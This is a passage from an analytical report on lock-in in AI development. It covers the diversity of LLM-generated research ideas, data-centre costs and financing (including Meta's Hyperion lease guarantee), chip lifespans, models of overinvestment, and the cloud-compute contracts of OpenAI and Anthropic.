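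Automated research could have a larger effect, because one model can propose thousands of projects. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, tested how varied such proposals are. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier studies that the paper had probably built on. They then gave summaries of those studies to nine language models and asked for a new idea.

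Between 47 and 64 percent of each model's ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. Longer reasoning made the ideas less varied in both models tested. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of these connecting ideas from 50 to 71 percent. Replacing something was the main step proposed in 9.1 percent of human ideas, but in only 0.9 percent of ideas from the two models examined on this point. This difference may matter for lock-in, because a field that only combines existing methods is unlikely to abandon any of them.

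The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the human ideas came from thousands of authors, while each model was a single source answering in one attempt. More capable models have since appeared, and systems that run experiments and revise their plans may behave differently. But *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found the same pattern in product ideas. Those from AI were seven times as likely as human ones to rank among the best 10 percent, yet they were more similar to each other. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that scoring ideas one at a time cannot detect this similarity, since a thousand ideas may each look new and still follow a few templates.

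Some automated research systems do spread their work across a range of topics or methods. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) tracked the papers of one system, FARS, and found that it kept returning to less common topics instead of settling on a few main themes. According to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents that carry out whole social science studies are methodologically diverse.

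Making many attempts could also offset a strong bias. Suppose 100 agents choose independently among ten approaches, each with a 91 percent chance of picking the favourite and a 1 percent chance of picking each of the others. The probability that no agent tries a particular unpopular approach is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. With 1,000 agents it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Cheap automated research could therefore widen the search even if most of it goes to the favourite approach. But extra agents won't help with ideas the model never generates, and somebody still has to notice the few unusual results and pay to follow them up.

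### When concentration makes sense

Concentration may be a good response to a method's success. The OECD essay acknowledges that it could make research more efficient by keeping people out of dead ends. When computer vision researchers dropped their older methods after 2012, the field became less varied for a time, but they were right to switch to a method that made far fewer errors. Klinger and colleagues accept that some diversity may be a bad sign, for instance if academics keep using outdated techniques because they lack the skills or equipment for newer ones.

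A topic's share of papers can also fall while the topic grows. Suppose a field has 300 papers divided equally among three topics. If it grows to 10,000 papers, with shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent, its Rao-Stirling score falls from 0.67 to 0.34. Yet each of the smaller topics now has 1,000 papers, up from 100. Something like this has probably happened in AI, which accounted for a fifth of all new papers on arXiv by the first half of 2020. Klinger and colleagues note that measures based on shares may understate the range of ideas in such a fast-growing field.

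Labels can also hide variety. In Klinger's data, topics typical of the "neural and evolutionary computing" category lost share during the 2010s, just as neural networks were taking over the field, probably because researchers developed many of the new techniques in computer vision and language instead. A paper on "large language models" may be about a standard transformer, a hybrid with linear attention or a text diffusion model, and these differences greatly affect switching costs.

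These points weaken the case that AI research has narrowed to a harmful degree, but a growing number of papers is only limited reassurance, because even many papers that test an approach on small models may not show whether it would work in a large one. MiniMax, for example, discovered the main weakness of its hybrid only at a larger scale. The OECD essay also argues that investing in a single family of techniques is risky when nobody can be sure how far it will go, just as it is risky to buy only one company's shares.

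Deciding how widely to spread research effort is harder. Klinger and colleagues expect governments to favour techniques that already work, to have trouble telling which neglected ideas are promising, and to have far less money than the large technology companies. They propose estimating the minimum activity a research topic needs to survive. This minimum would be more useful than the topic's share of all papers, because a small group that can train students and run its own experiments may be enough to keep an approach available.

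## The data-centre build-out and Meta's Hyperion lease

Companies building data centres are spending far more than any research group. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that an AI data centre costs about $41 billion per gigawatt of electrical power, and expects US developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. Completing these and starting work on later projects would cost about $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. For comparison, an earlier draft of the paper put investment in American railways at 2.4 percent of GDP between 1865 and 1890, and in telecoms at 0.8 percent between 1996 and 2003.

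Much of this money is not yet committed. According to Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026), OpenAI and Oracle had already arranged financing for nearly a gigawatt of extra capacity at Abilene, Texas, but abandoned it after OpenAI's cash forecasts changed. The lawyer John Coyle guesses in KIOS's *Could today's AI data centers become tomorrow's abandoned eyesores?* that only about a third of the forecast electricity demand from data centres will appear. An owner becomes committed to a campus when it starts paying for construction and equipment, which may be long after the announcement.

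Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised their combined capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the companies' cash from operations for the first time, so they have to borrow or find someone else to own the buildings.

### Which parts could serve another purpose

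In Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Data Centers*, a set of lecture slides, the cost of a typical 200-megawatt campus divides as follows:

| Part | Cost | Useful life | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers | $3.9 billion | 4–6 years | Any approach that runs on GPUs |
| Networking, storage and other computing equipment | $1.7 billion | A few years | Most kinds of computing |
| Building and cooling | $2.2 billion | Decades, with upgrades | Other data-centre work, but little else |
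| Substations and grid connection | $0.4 billion | 30–35 years | Any large electricity user at the site |

GPUs are specific assets, but they can run models other than transformers. Their owners would therefore lose the most if the field moved to an approach that needed different chips or far less compute.

A building depends even less on the design of the model, but the equipment inside it has changed quickly. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of current AI chips draws well over 100 and often needs liquid cooling. Many older data centres cannot support such racks without extensive rebuilding. The next generation may draw 130 to 250 kilowatts, so today's buildings could face the same problem.

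Finding a use outside computing is harder still. KIOS describes a five-storey data centre in Hartford, Connecticut, that closed in 2008. Investors proposed several new uses, including a lease to a university, but none worked out. The city took over the property in 2015 but didn't begin demolishing it until October 2026, by which time the mayor called it an almost $10 million problem. But Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says owners can keep upgrading a well-maintained site for a very long time. That is plausible in a city with many customers for computing, but less so at a remote site chosen for its cheap power.

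The grid connection is the cheapest part of the campus and probably the easiest to reuse. Mondaq's *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom* puts the usual wait for a new connection at 24 to 72 months, so a later builder would pay for a site that already has power, whatever approach to AI it planned to run there. Power plants, which these figures exclude, can also sell to other customers if they are connected to the grid. A plant that serves only one remote campus would first need a line to the grid.

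Some of the cost falls on people who had no part in the decision. Coyle notes that when a utility strengthens the grid for a data centre that closes or never opens, its other customers keep paying for the work. Susquehanna County in Pennsylvania requires data-centre owners to post financial security worth 110 percent of the estimated cost of dismantling the site, minus the salvage value of the equipment. A rule like this makes owners consider the cost of leaving before they build, although it doesn't make leaving cheaper.

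### How long the chips last

GPU servers account for almost half the cost of a campus, so the strength of any lock-in depends heavily on how long they stay useful. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a Princeton technology policy article, Kshirsagar argues that AI chips last one to three years, although companies spread their cost over five or six. Kshirsagar cites an unnamed Google engineer who said that a GPU running 60 to 70 percent of the time survives for one or two years, and three at most. Newer chips can also make a working chip uneconomic. Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as the H100 of 2022, so an owner may earn more by using the H100's electricity to power a GB200 instead.

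If a company buys $40 billion of hardware and spreads the cost over three years, it reports an expense of $13.3 billion a year. If it spreads the cost over six years, the annual expense falls to $6.7 billion. Kshirsagar argues that the lower figure helps the largest companies attract capital and charge low prices while their customers are still choosing a supplier. But the company pays $40 billion in cash either way, and investors can see that payment in its accounts.

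The estimate of one to three years is probably too low. In November 2025 the head of CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, said that customers had booked all its A100 chips, which Nvidia announced in 2020, and that it had rented a batch of H100s to a new customer at 95 percent of the original price. These prices reflected a shortage of compute, however, and might drop if demand fell.

Equipment with a short life weakens lock-in because it soon needs replacing anyway. If chips last four years and a company buys the same number every year, it replaces a quarter of them annually, and the average chip has two years left. The company could switch to another kind of chip within four years without scrapping any that still worked. A utility that chose a light-water reactor in 1970 could not expect a similar opportunity for decades.

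But the company also has to commit repeatedly. Keeping a 200-megawatt campus full for twenty years would take five sets of computing equipment at $5.6 billion each, or $28 billion, compared with $2.6 billion for the building and its power supply. Each purchase is an opportunity to choose differently, but equipment that fits the existing building has an advantage, and a similar advantage helped railway gauges last. Refilling the campus costs $5.6 billion, while starting from nothing costs $8.2 billion. If running costs are equal, a rival design that cannot use the building would have to cost less than $5.6 billion in total to be the cheaper choice, whereas $8 billion would have been low enough before the campus was built.

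### Why firms may build too much

Each of these commitments could make sense for the company making it, but together they could still exceed what the market needs. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models AI investment as a contest in which a few firms end up with most of the revenue.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Five firms compete for a market worth 100, and each wins a share equal to its share of total spending. If a firm spends x and its four rivals together spend r, its profit is:

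100 × x / (x + r) − x

Suppose each firm spends 10, which is enough in total to serve every customer. Each receives 20 and makes a profit of 10. If one firm raises its spending to 15, its share rises to 15/55, its revenue to 27.3 and its profit to 12.3. The market is still worth 100, so the extra revenue comes entirely from the other four firms, whose profits fall to 8.2 each. They have the same reason to spend more. Firms stop raising their spending once each spends 16, because one more unit would then bring in only 0.99 of extra revenue. Total spending is now 80, or 1.6 times the amount needed to serve every customer, and the firms' combined profit has fallen from 50 to 20.

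The incentive is stronger if the biggest spenders' share of revenue exceeds their share of spending. Suppose a firm that spends 1 percent more than a rival earns 1.2 percent more revenue than that rival. Each of the five firms would then spend 19.2, and together they would keep only 4 of the 100.

Early commitment makes a bust more likely. Firms build before they know how large the market will be because the first to open may win customers before its rivals. If five firms spend 80 in total and the market turns out to be worth only 70, they lose 10 between them. Had they known the market's size, they would have spent 11.2 each, or 56 in total, and made a combined profit of 14. Waiting therefore has option value for the group, even though a firm that waits alone may lose customers to its rivals.

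A firm that invests with borrowed money can fail when returns disappoint. In the bad case, each firm has spent 16 and receives 14. A firm that used its own money loses 2 and carries on. A firm that borrowed 90 percent of the 16 owes 14.4 before interest, which it cannot repay. Its lenders then sell the chips, but the most likely buyers are other AI firms with the same problem, so prices fall and the lenders lose more. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that these losses grow with debt, and that a larger boom ends in a deeper bust.

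Links between firms can spread the damage. If a chipmaker owns part of a customer that fails, it loses both its investment and its sales to that customer. Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* describes a model by Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su in which removing payment links between firms reduced private losses by roughly 30 percent.

After fitting the full model to company accounts and published deals, Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, and calls this baseline conservative. The estimate rises to about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer new users. Much of the extra capacity is worth having when cheaper compute leads to many new uses. With fewer new uses, the market needs less capacity, but firms still race for the same revenue. In the invented example,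 if 27 were enough to serve everyone, spending of 80 would be about three times the efficient level.

The result also depends on there being only a few winners. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* notes that in July 2026 a Chinese laboratory released a free model that came close to the leading American ones. If rivals can catch up that quickly, a lead is worth less, and firms that recognise this have less reason to race. Building too much is also different from building the wrong thing, since all five firms in the example could have chosen the best approach to AI and still bought too many chips for it.

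### What the spending implies if firms are right

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the assumption that firms do not knowingly invest at a loss, and ask how productive AI would have to be to justify the spending. In their model, the amount of capital that firms want rises in proportion to productivity. The five largest spenders invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced equipment wearing out at 25 percent a year, they owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have invested about $2,452 billion, including forecasts for the last two years. If m is the factor by which productivity has risen, then:

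620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m] = 2,452

The first term in the brackets is the cost of replacing a year's wear on the old equipment, the second is the cost of the expansion, and the third is the cost of replacing three years' wear on the larger stock. Solving the equation gives m = 2.69, so the spending makes sense if AI has made this capital about 2.7 times as productive.

Wachter and Wachter calculate that this alone would add 5 percentage points to US economic growth by 2030. Two more jumps of the same size would bring the total to 58 points. The larger figure assumes a 50 percent chance of another jump in each of two years, so it does not follow from the spending. Even 5 points is far above an earlier estimate by Acemoglu, who studied which work tasks AI could do and expected it to raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

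The method measures what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble or a race. As a partial check, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The necessary rise in productivity then ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. This does not rule out a race, because all five companies could expect to be the only survivor when at most one of them can be.

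The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Someone who saw the five firms in the example spend 80 could correctly conclude that they expected the market to be worth at least that much, but could not tell that 50 would have been enough. So AI may be as valuable as the spending suggests, and companies may still be building more than they need. The BIS result matters more for lock-in because it explains why a company might keep buying the same equipment even if it would prefer to wait for a better approach.

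### Hyperion as a purchased option

Meta found a way to build a data centre quickly while keeping the right to leave it. In December 2024 it started work on Hyperion, a campus of about 2 gigawatts in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 it sold 80 percent of the project to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. The new joint venture borrowed about $27 billion, roughly 90 percent of the project's value, and must repay it by 2049.

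The project covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not chips. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, computing equipment for a campus of this size would cost about $58 billion more. Meta could move that equipment to another site if it left.

Meta will rent the whole campus from the venture under an initial four-year lease, which should begin in 2029. The four-year term matches the life of a generation of chips. Meta can extend the lease four times, to 2049, and can give up all or part of the campus at each renewal.

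Lenders would not normally advance $27 billion for twenty years to a landlord whose only tenant could leave after four. Meta therefore gave a residual value guarantee, a promise that the campus will be worth at least a set amount if it leaves. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), this promise was what set off a bidding war among lenders. If G is the guaranteed value and S is the price the campus fetches, Meta owes:

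max(0, G − S)

Perera (2026), in *The Clocks on One Building*, puts the guarantee at about $28 billion to begin with, falling over the first sixteen years of operation. The parties set the amounts so that the venture can repay its debt, so the remaining debt is a reasonable guide to G. If the venture repays $27.3 billion in equal annual instalments over the twenty years of leases, the figures in billions of dollars are roughly:

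| Meta leaves in | Debt remaining | Meta owes if the campus sells for 20 | Meta owes if it sells for 10 | Meta owes if it sells for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 24 | 4 | 14 | 19 |
| 2037 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 2041 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 2045 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The contract caps the payment and makes it subject to conditions, so Meta might owe less in some cases.

Suppose Meta is deciding in 2033 whether to stay. Its rent has to cover debt instalments of about $2.5 billion a year, and the remaining sixteen years of instalments are worth $24 billion in 2033 at the debt's interest rate. If the campus would sell for $10 billion, leaving would cost Meta $14 billion, which is $10 billion less than staying. The saving would fall to $5 billion if the campus would sell for only $5 billion. As long as the sale price is below the guaranteed value, Meta saves an amount equal to that price by leaving,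 which is also what an owner would recover by selling the campus.

The right to leave therefore makes this lease better for Meta than an ordinary twenty-year lease, but gives Meta little that it would not have had as an owner. The right is most useful if Meta alone changes course while other companies still want data centres, because the campus would then sell for a good price. It would protect Meta least if the whole field moved to an approach that needed much less compute, which is the case most relevant to technological lock-in. Few buyers would then want the campus, and Meta would owe nearly the full guarantee.

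The arrangement also raised Meta's costs. The debt's interest rate is 6.58 percent, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates is at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid to borrow directly. The difference adds over $5 billion in interest over the life of the debt, which Meta bears through higher rent. The bonds soon rose from 100 to 110 cents per dollar of debt, which suggests that Meta may have paid more than it had to. The fund manager PIMCO, which had bought almost $18 billion of the bonds, made about $2 billion.

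Meta probably valued the lease's accounting treatment more than its flexibility. US accounting rules require a company to record later leases only if it is likely enough to renew them, and a guarantee only if it will probably have to pay. Meta judged neither renewal nor payment likely enough, so it records neither the later leases nor the guarantee, although it must either renew or accept the guarantee's terms. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that keeping the debt off its books helps Meta to be valued like a software company, and that this is worth far more than the extra interest.

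### Who bears the remaining risk

Meta carries the risk of delays and cost overruns until the campus opens, and most of the risk that the campus loses value afterwards. The Blue Owl funds own most of the venture's equity, so they gain if the campus sells for more than the venture owes and could lose their investment if it sells for less. The bondholders lose only if Meta's guarantee fails, either because Meta cannot pay or because the contract's conditions are not met. The rating agency S&P concluded that the guarantee would cover the remaining debt in most plausible cases where Meta leaves.

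In a $35 billion deal in June 2026, investors bought chips and leased them to Anthropic, according to Chicago Booth. Broadcom, which makes the chips, promised to cover any shortfall if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the debt. But a slump in AI that triggered this guarantee would also make it harder for Broadcom to pay, because it would lower Broadcom's income as well as the price of used chips. Meta is in a safer position because it earns most of its money from advertising.

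Losses would also reach people who never chose to invest in AI. The same Chicago Booth article estimates that a severe fall in the value of AI companies could cause $60 billion to $140 billion of loan losses. The first losses would fall mainly on private credit funds, which lend in place of banks, and therefore on the pension plans and endowments that invest in them. Banks would be better protected than in 2008, because others would absorb losses first.

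Other campuses now have similar terms. In July 2026 Meta agreed to a venture with BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* reports that the deal includes $12.5 billion of debt, a four-year lease with four extensions and guarantees of about $13 billion. The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments among hyperscalers, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. If several hyperscalers gave up campuses in the same year, they would compete for the same few buyers, and each would owe more under any guarantee it had given.

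### Tighter credit in autumn 2026

Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that by September 2026 investors had become cautious about AI companies' bonds but were still bidding eagerly for those of banks and industrial firms. Two months later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* reported at least 18 data-centre financings with yields (annual returns to lenders) of 10 percent or more. The yield on the safest data-centre bonds had risen from under 5 percent at the start of the year to nearly 7 percent.

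Exit rights were one of the main reasons investors became more cautious about financing data centres. A hedge fund turned down a deal because the customer could withdraw if the project ran more than three months late. In October Oracle gave notice that it might defer payments if a large data centre in New Mexico was delayed. The investment firm KKR was avoiding remote sites because they could be hard to reuse once a lease ended. Lenders are therefore charging more for the kind of flexibility Meta obtained in 2025, or refusing to offer it. This could make new campuses harder for companies to leave, although they will probably build fewer of them.

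The selloff in AI debt has affected the largest companies much less than others. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* compared yields with those on very safe bonds. Over the three months to early December, the gap widened by a median of 1.18 percentage points for data-centre projects, but by only 0.15 points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It widened by 1.78 points for Oracle, which has much more debt relative to its income. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5 percent, though it expected to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on a loan secured by Nvidia chips.

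Companies normally borrow less when interest rates rise, but Vossos reports in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* that hyperscalers sold more bonds in 2026 as yields rose. Bankers expected them to spend around $1 trillion in 2027. Their increased borrowing is what one would expect if falling behind would cost them more than another point or two of interest. Expensive credit may therefore stop the smaller builders first and leave more of the compute with the companies most committed to the present approach.

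The strain had not become a general crisis by the end of November. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble more likely to spread, but found that effects on other markets had so far been limited. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports that some private credit funds were becoming more selective about data-centre deals.

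### What a bust would do to other approaches

A bust could help rival approaches by making hardware cheap. After the 1990s telecoms boom, 47 local telephone companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and other carriers bought their fibre-optic cables cheaply and used them for decades. Kshirsagar doubts that AI chips would help newcomers in the same way, because a company with three-year-old chips could not compete with one running the latest models on the latest hardware.

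That is a good argument about selling AI services, but a weaker one about research. A group testing a new approach needs enough compute for a convincing trial and can wait longer for the result. If GPU time fell from $2 to 50 cents an hour, for example, training the text diffusion model LLaDA would cost about $65,000 instead of $260,000. Prices could fall that far in a glut, since an H100 with its cooling uses only about 12 cents of electricity an hour. Buildings and grid connections would stay useful longer than the chips, as the fibre did. But approaches that need a different kind of chip, such as spiking networks, could use only the space and the power.

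A bust could also cut the money for AI research of every kind. The BIS warned in its annual report that disappointing returns could cause a sudden withdrawal of financing and a long slump in investment (reported in Fortune, 2026). A company short of cash would probably close its more speculative projects before cutting products that bring in revenue. West (2026) warned the US Senate's banking committee that the market was making "a singular bet on AI" at the expense of future innovation. If that bet fails, investors may stop funding approaches that nobody has tried on a large scale, along with the one that disappointed them.

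The speed of the bust would affect which of these effects is stronger. According to Chicago Booth's article, losses would probably appear gradually, through failed refinancing, delayed projects and private restructurings, because many of the lenders do not depend on short-term funding. Many chips would then be old by the time anyone sold them cheaply, while research budgets could shrink within a year. A sudden wave of failures would put more usable chips on the market, but it would also frighten more investors.

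In either case, cheap chips would be of little use without people with the time and salaries to use them. CIFAR's small programme helped keep such a group of neural-network researchers together. A similar group with secure funding could run several times as many experiments during a glut, but one that depended on a struggling company might break up before chips became cheap.

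## OpenAI's cloud contracts: how commitments affect competition

A developer can commit to years of spending on compute by agreeing to rent a data centre instead of owning one. OpenAI has signed about $730 billion of contracts for compute. Long contracts can reduce competition if they keep scarce chips from other developers or stop a customer from changing supplier. They can also increase competition, because lenders will finance hardware for a young company that has promised to pay for it over many years.

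### From one supplier to several

OpenAI was a small research laboratory when Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, the agreement made Microsoft the only company that could supply OpenAI's technology to businesses. OpenAI could run its models only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. OpenAI later needed more compute than Microsoft could provide. In January 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI order new capacity elsewhere, but only if Microsoft had first declined to supply it. That October Microsoft gave up this right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

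Amazon then became a major investor too. According to the news site index.vn, it agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which expanded an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS). Quartz (2026) cites reports that Microsoft considered suing both companies for infringing its remaining exclusive rights. Instead, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in April. Microsoft (2026) listed the new terms:

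- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, but they appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.
- Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now have licences too.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

OpenAI therefore negotiated its way out of exclusivity in less than seven years, without a regulator forcing the change, but it had to concede something each time. In 2025 it placed the Azure order, and in 2026 it gave up Microsoft's payments on the OpenAI products that Microsoft resold, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI could make these concessions because other suppliers badly wanted its business. A developer with less bargaining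 power might have had to remain exclusive.

OpenAI now has more suppliers but much larger obligations. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the contracts that suppliers and OpenAI have announced, at their maximum value:

| Supplier | OpenAI's contracts | Can OpenAI cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed |
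| Amazon | About $138 billion | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42 billion | In part |

The suppliers also depend on OpenAI. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for almost 11 percent of Microsoft's sales in the quarter to September 2026. Microsoft also owned 24 percent of OpenAI. Oracle is more exposed, because it has had to borrow heavily to build for a single customer. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, writes that in November Oracle dismissed in advance any media reports that the contract was not fully funded. A supplier in that position would probably rather renegotiate than let its customer fail, so the face value of the contracts may overstate how firmly they bind OpenAI.

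### How a contract can tie a developer to its supplier

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes several contract terms that can make it expensive to leave a supplier. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the documents they reviewed go up to September 2024, before most of OpenAI's current contracts existed.

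Exclusivity, the simplest of these terms, means the developer may not buy from anyone else. Other cloud companies then lose the chance to grow by serving a very large customer.

A minimum-spending contract allows the developer to buy elsewhere but makes it pay its first supplier anyway. Suppose a developer has promised to spend 100 a year with one cloud, and a rival offers the same capacity for 60. Switching would raise the developer's total bill to 160, so until the contract ends, the rival's offer is useful only if the developer needs extra capacity. The same promise weakens the incentive to save compute. If the developer uses compute worth 150 a year and finds a method that needs only half as much, its bill falls by 50 instead of 75. It could still use the remaining 25 of prepaid compute to try something new.

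Some cloud companies have invested in a developer on condition that it spends much of the money with them. Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023, committing up to $4 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. Suppose a cloud company can supply compute at a cost of 60 and normally sells it for 100. If it invests 100 and gets it all back in orders, it has spent only 60 for its shares, while an ordinary investor would have spent 100. It can therefore offer the developer better terms. This advantage disappears when compute is scarce, because the cloud company could have sold the same capacity to someone else for 100.

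Such commitments have since grown much faster than the investments. According to Fortune, Amazon had invested about $13 billion in Anthropic by June 2026 and might invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has promised Amazon $110 billion, more than three times the combined $33 billion.

Software can tie a developer to a supplier even after a contract has ended. Nvidia's CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips, and code written for Google's or Amazon's chips also needs changes before it runs well elsewhere. The FTC's staff found that cloud companies designed chips with their partners, and that one cloud company wanted to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips. The staff also noted that Microsoft had built a supercomputer specifically for training OpenAI's models, and other developers might find it hard to use.

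A large developer can overcome this problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia and AMD GPUs. It has to pay engineers to support all four, which a startup with ten engineers could hardly do, but it can then move work to whichever supplier has capacity.

Cloud companies may also charge egress fees when a customer moves data out. At 5 cents a gigabyte, moving 10 million gigabytes would cost $500,000. That could deter a small company, or one that wants to use two clouds every day, but it is tiny compared with OpenAI's contracts. A trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, so moving its weights would cost $100.

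### What the regulators did next

The FTC's staff called for further attention to switching costs, scarce compute and the flow of confidential information to cloud companies. Their best evidence that large contracts can keep other developers from getting compute comes from 2023, when one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs for short periods and could not commit to long contracts. The staff did not know whether the shortage had eased since.

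The report came out three days before the change of administration in January 2025. That August, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance was still uncertain. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had also opened merger inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, but closed both.

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, a separate inquiry into cloud services as a whole, went further. Its final decision of July 2025 recommended considering Microsoft and AWS for "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose special rules on them. TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* reports that fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. The CMA attributed this to egress fees, incompatible systems, delays in sending data between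 clouds and a shortage of skills. These obstacles make it unlikely that customer satisfaction alone explains the low switching rate, though the rate by itself does not prove lock-in.

Microsoft and Amazon both objected. Microsoft said the decision ignored how competitive the market had become, with record investment and rapid changes driven by AI. In March 2026 the CMA's board took milder action than its own inquiry had recommended. The board accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on egress fees and on making their systems work together, according to Tech Policy Press. It decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, but not Amazon.

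Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* says that the speed of technological change and the government's wish for economic growth both influenced the decision, and that the board planned to review progress after six months. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, defended the result in *The Stack*, arguing that voluntary changes reduce the risk of unintended consequences. However, voluntary changes are easier to withdraw, and even if the companies keep their promises, lower egress fees will not release a developer from a minimum-spending contract.

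### Anthropic's hardware: rivals shut out, or a rival paid for?

Anthropic shows how commitments can help a challenger. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced almost that much debt to the project. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. They lent another $15.2 billion for data centres at five sites.

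In the chip deal, a company created only for this purpose borrows the money, buys the chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the lenders, and Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt against default. Google gives similar support to the data centres by guaranteeing the payments of Fluidstack, the company that rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic. It doesn't guarantee Anthropic's own payments there.

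This support made borrowing cheaper. Most of the debt that Broadcom protects pays 5.75 percent, while the $4.5 billion that it doesn't protect pays 8.5 percent. On $24 billion, the difference would be $660 million a year before any repayment. That is an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. Epoch AI points out that some investors were willing to rely on Anthropic and the chips alone, so the company could probably have borrowed some money without help.

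The guarantees let Anthropic build much faster than its income alone allowed, though they were not the only reason it could compete. Lenders arranged much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's annualized revenue rose above $47 billion by May. Google was in effect helping to finance a direct competitor to its own Gemini models, but it stood to gain because it owned part of Anthropic and would sell more TPUs.

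Some evidence also supports the opposite effect. Grid connections are scarce, and the five sites will supply 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment that other developers cannot use while Anthropic needs it. The first lease at one of them, Lake Mariner in New York State, lasts ten years. AIStockWire finds that OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89 percent of the contracts it tracks, a figure that excludes most of the compute that companies such as Google build for themselves. A new developer must either outbid OpenAI and Anthropic or wait for more capacity.

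Supplier support also favours approaches whose chips already sell widely. Broadcom and Google guarantee debt because they profit when more developers use TPUs. Makers of chips for spiking networks have no comparable sales to protect, so they have little reason to offer a $30 billion guarantee. These guarantees can therefore create a new competitor while making it harder for a different approach, such as spiking networks, to catch up.

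Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that a lack of finance was unlikely to limit compute growth soon. Lenders have since become more cautious about data centres, so a less established developer might not get similar terms today.

### What Anthropic now owes

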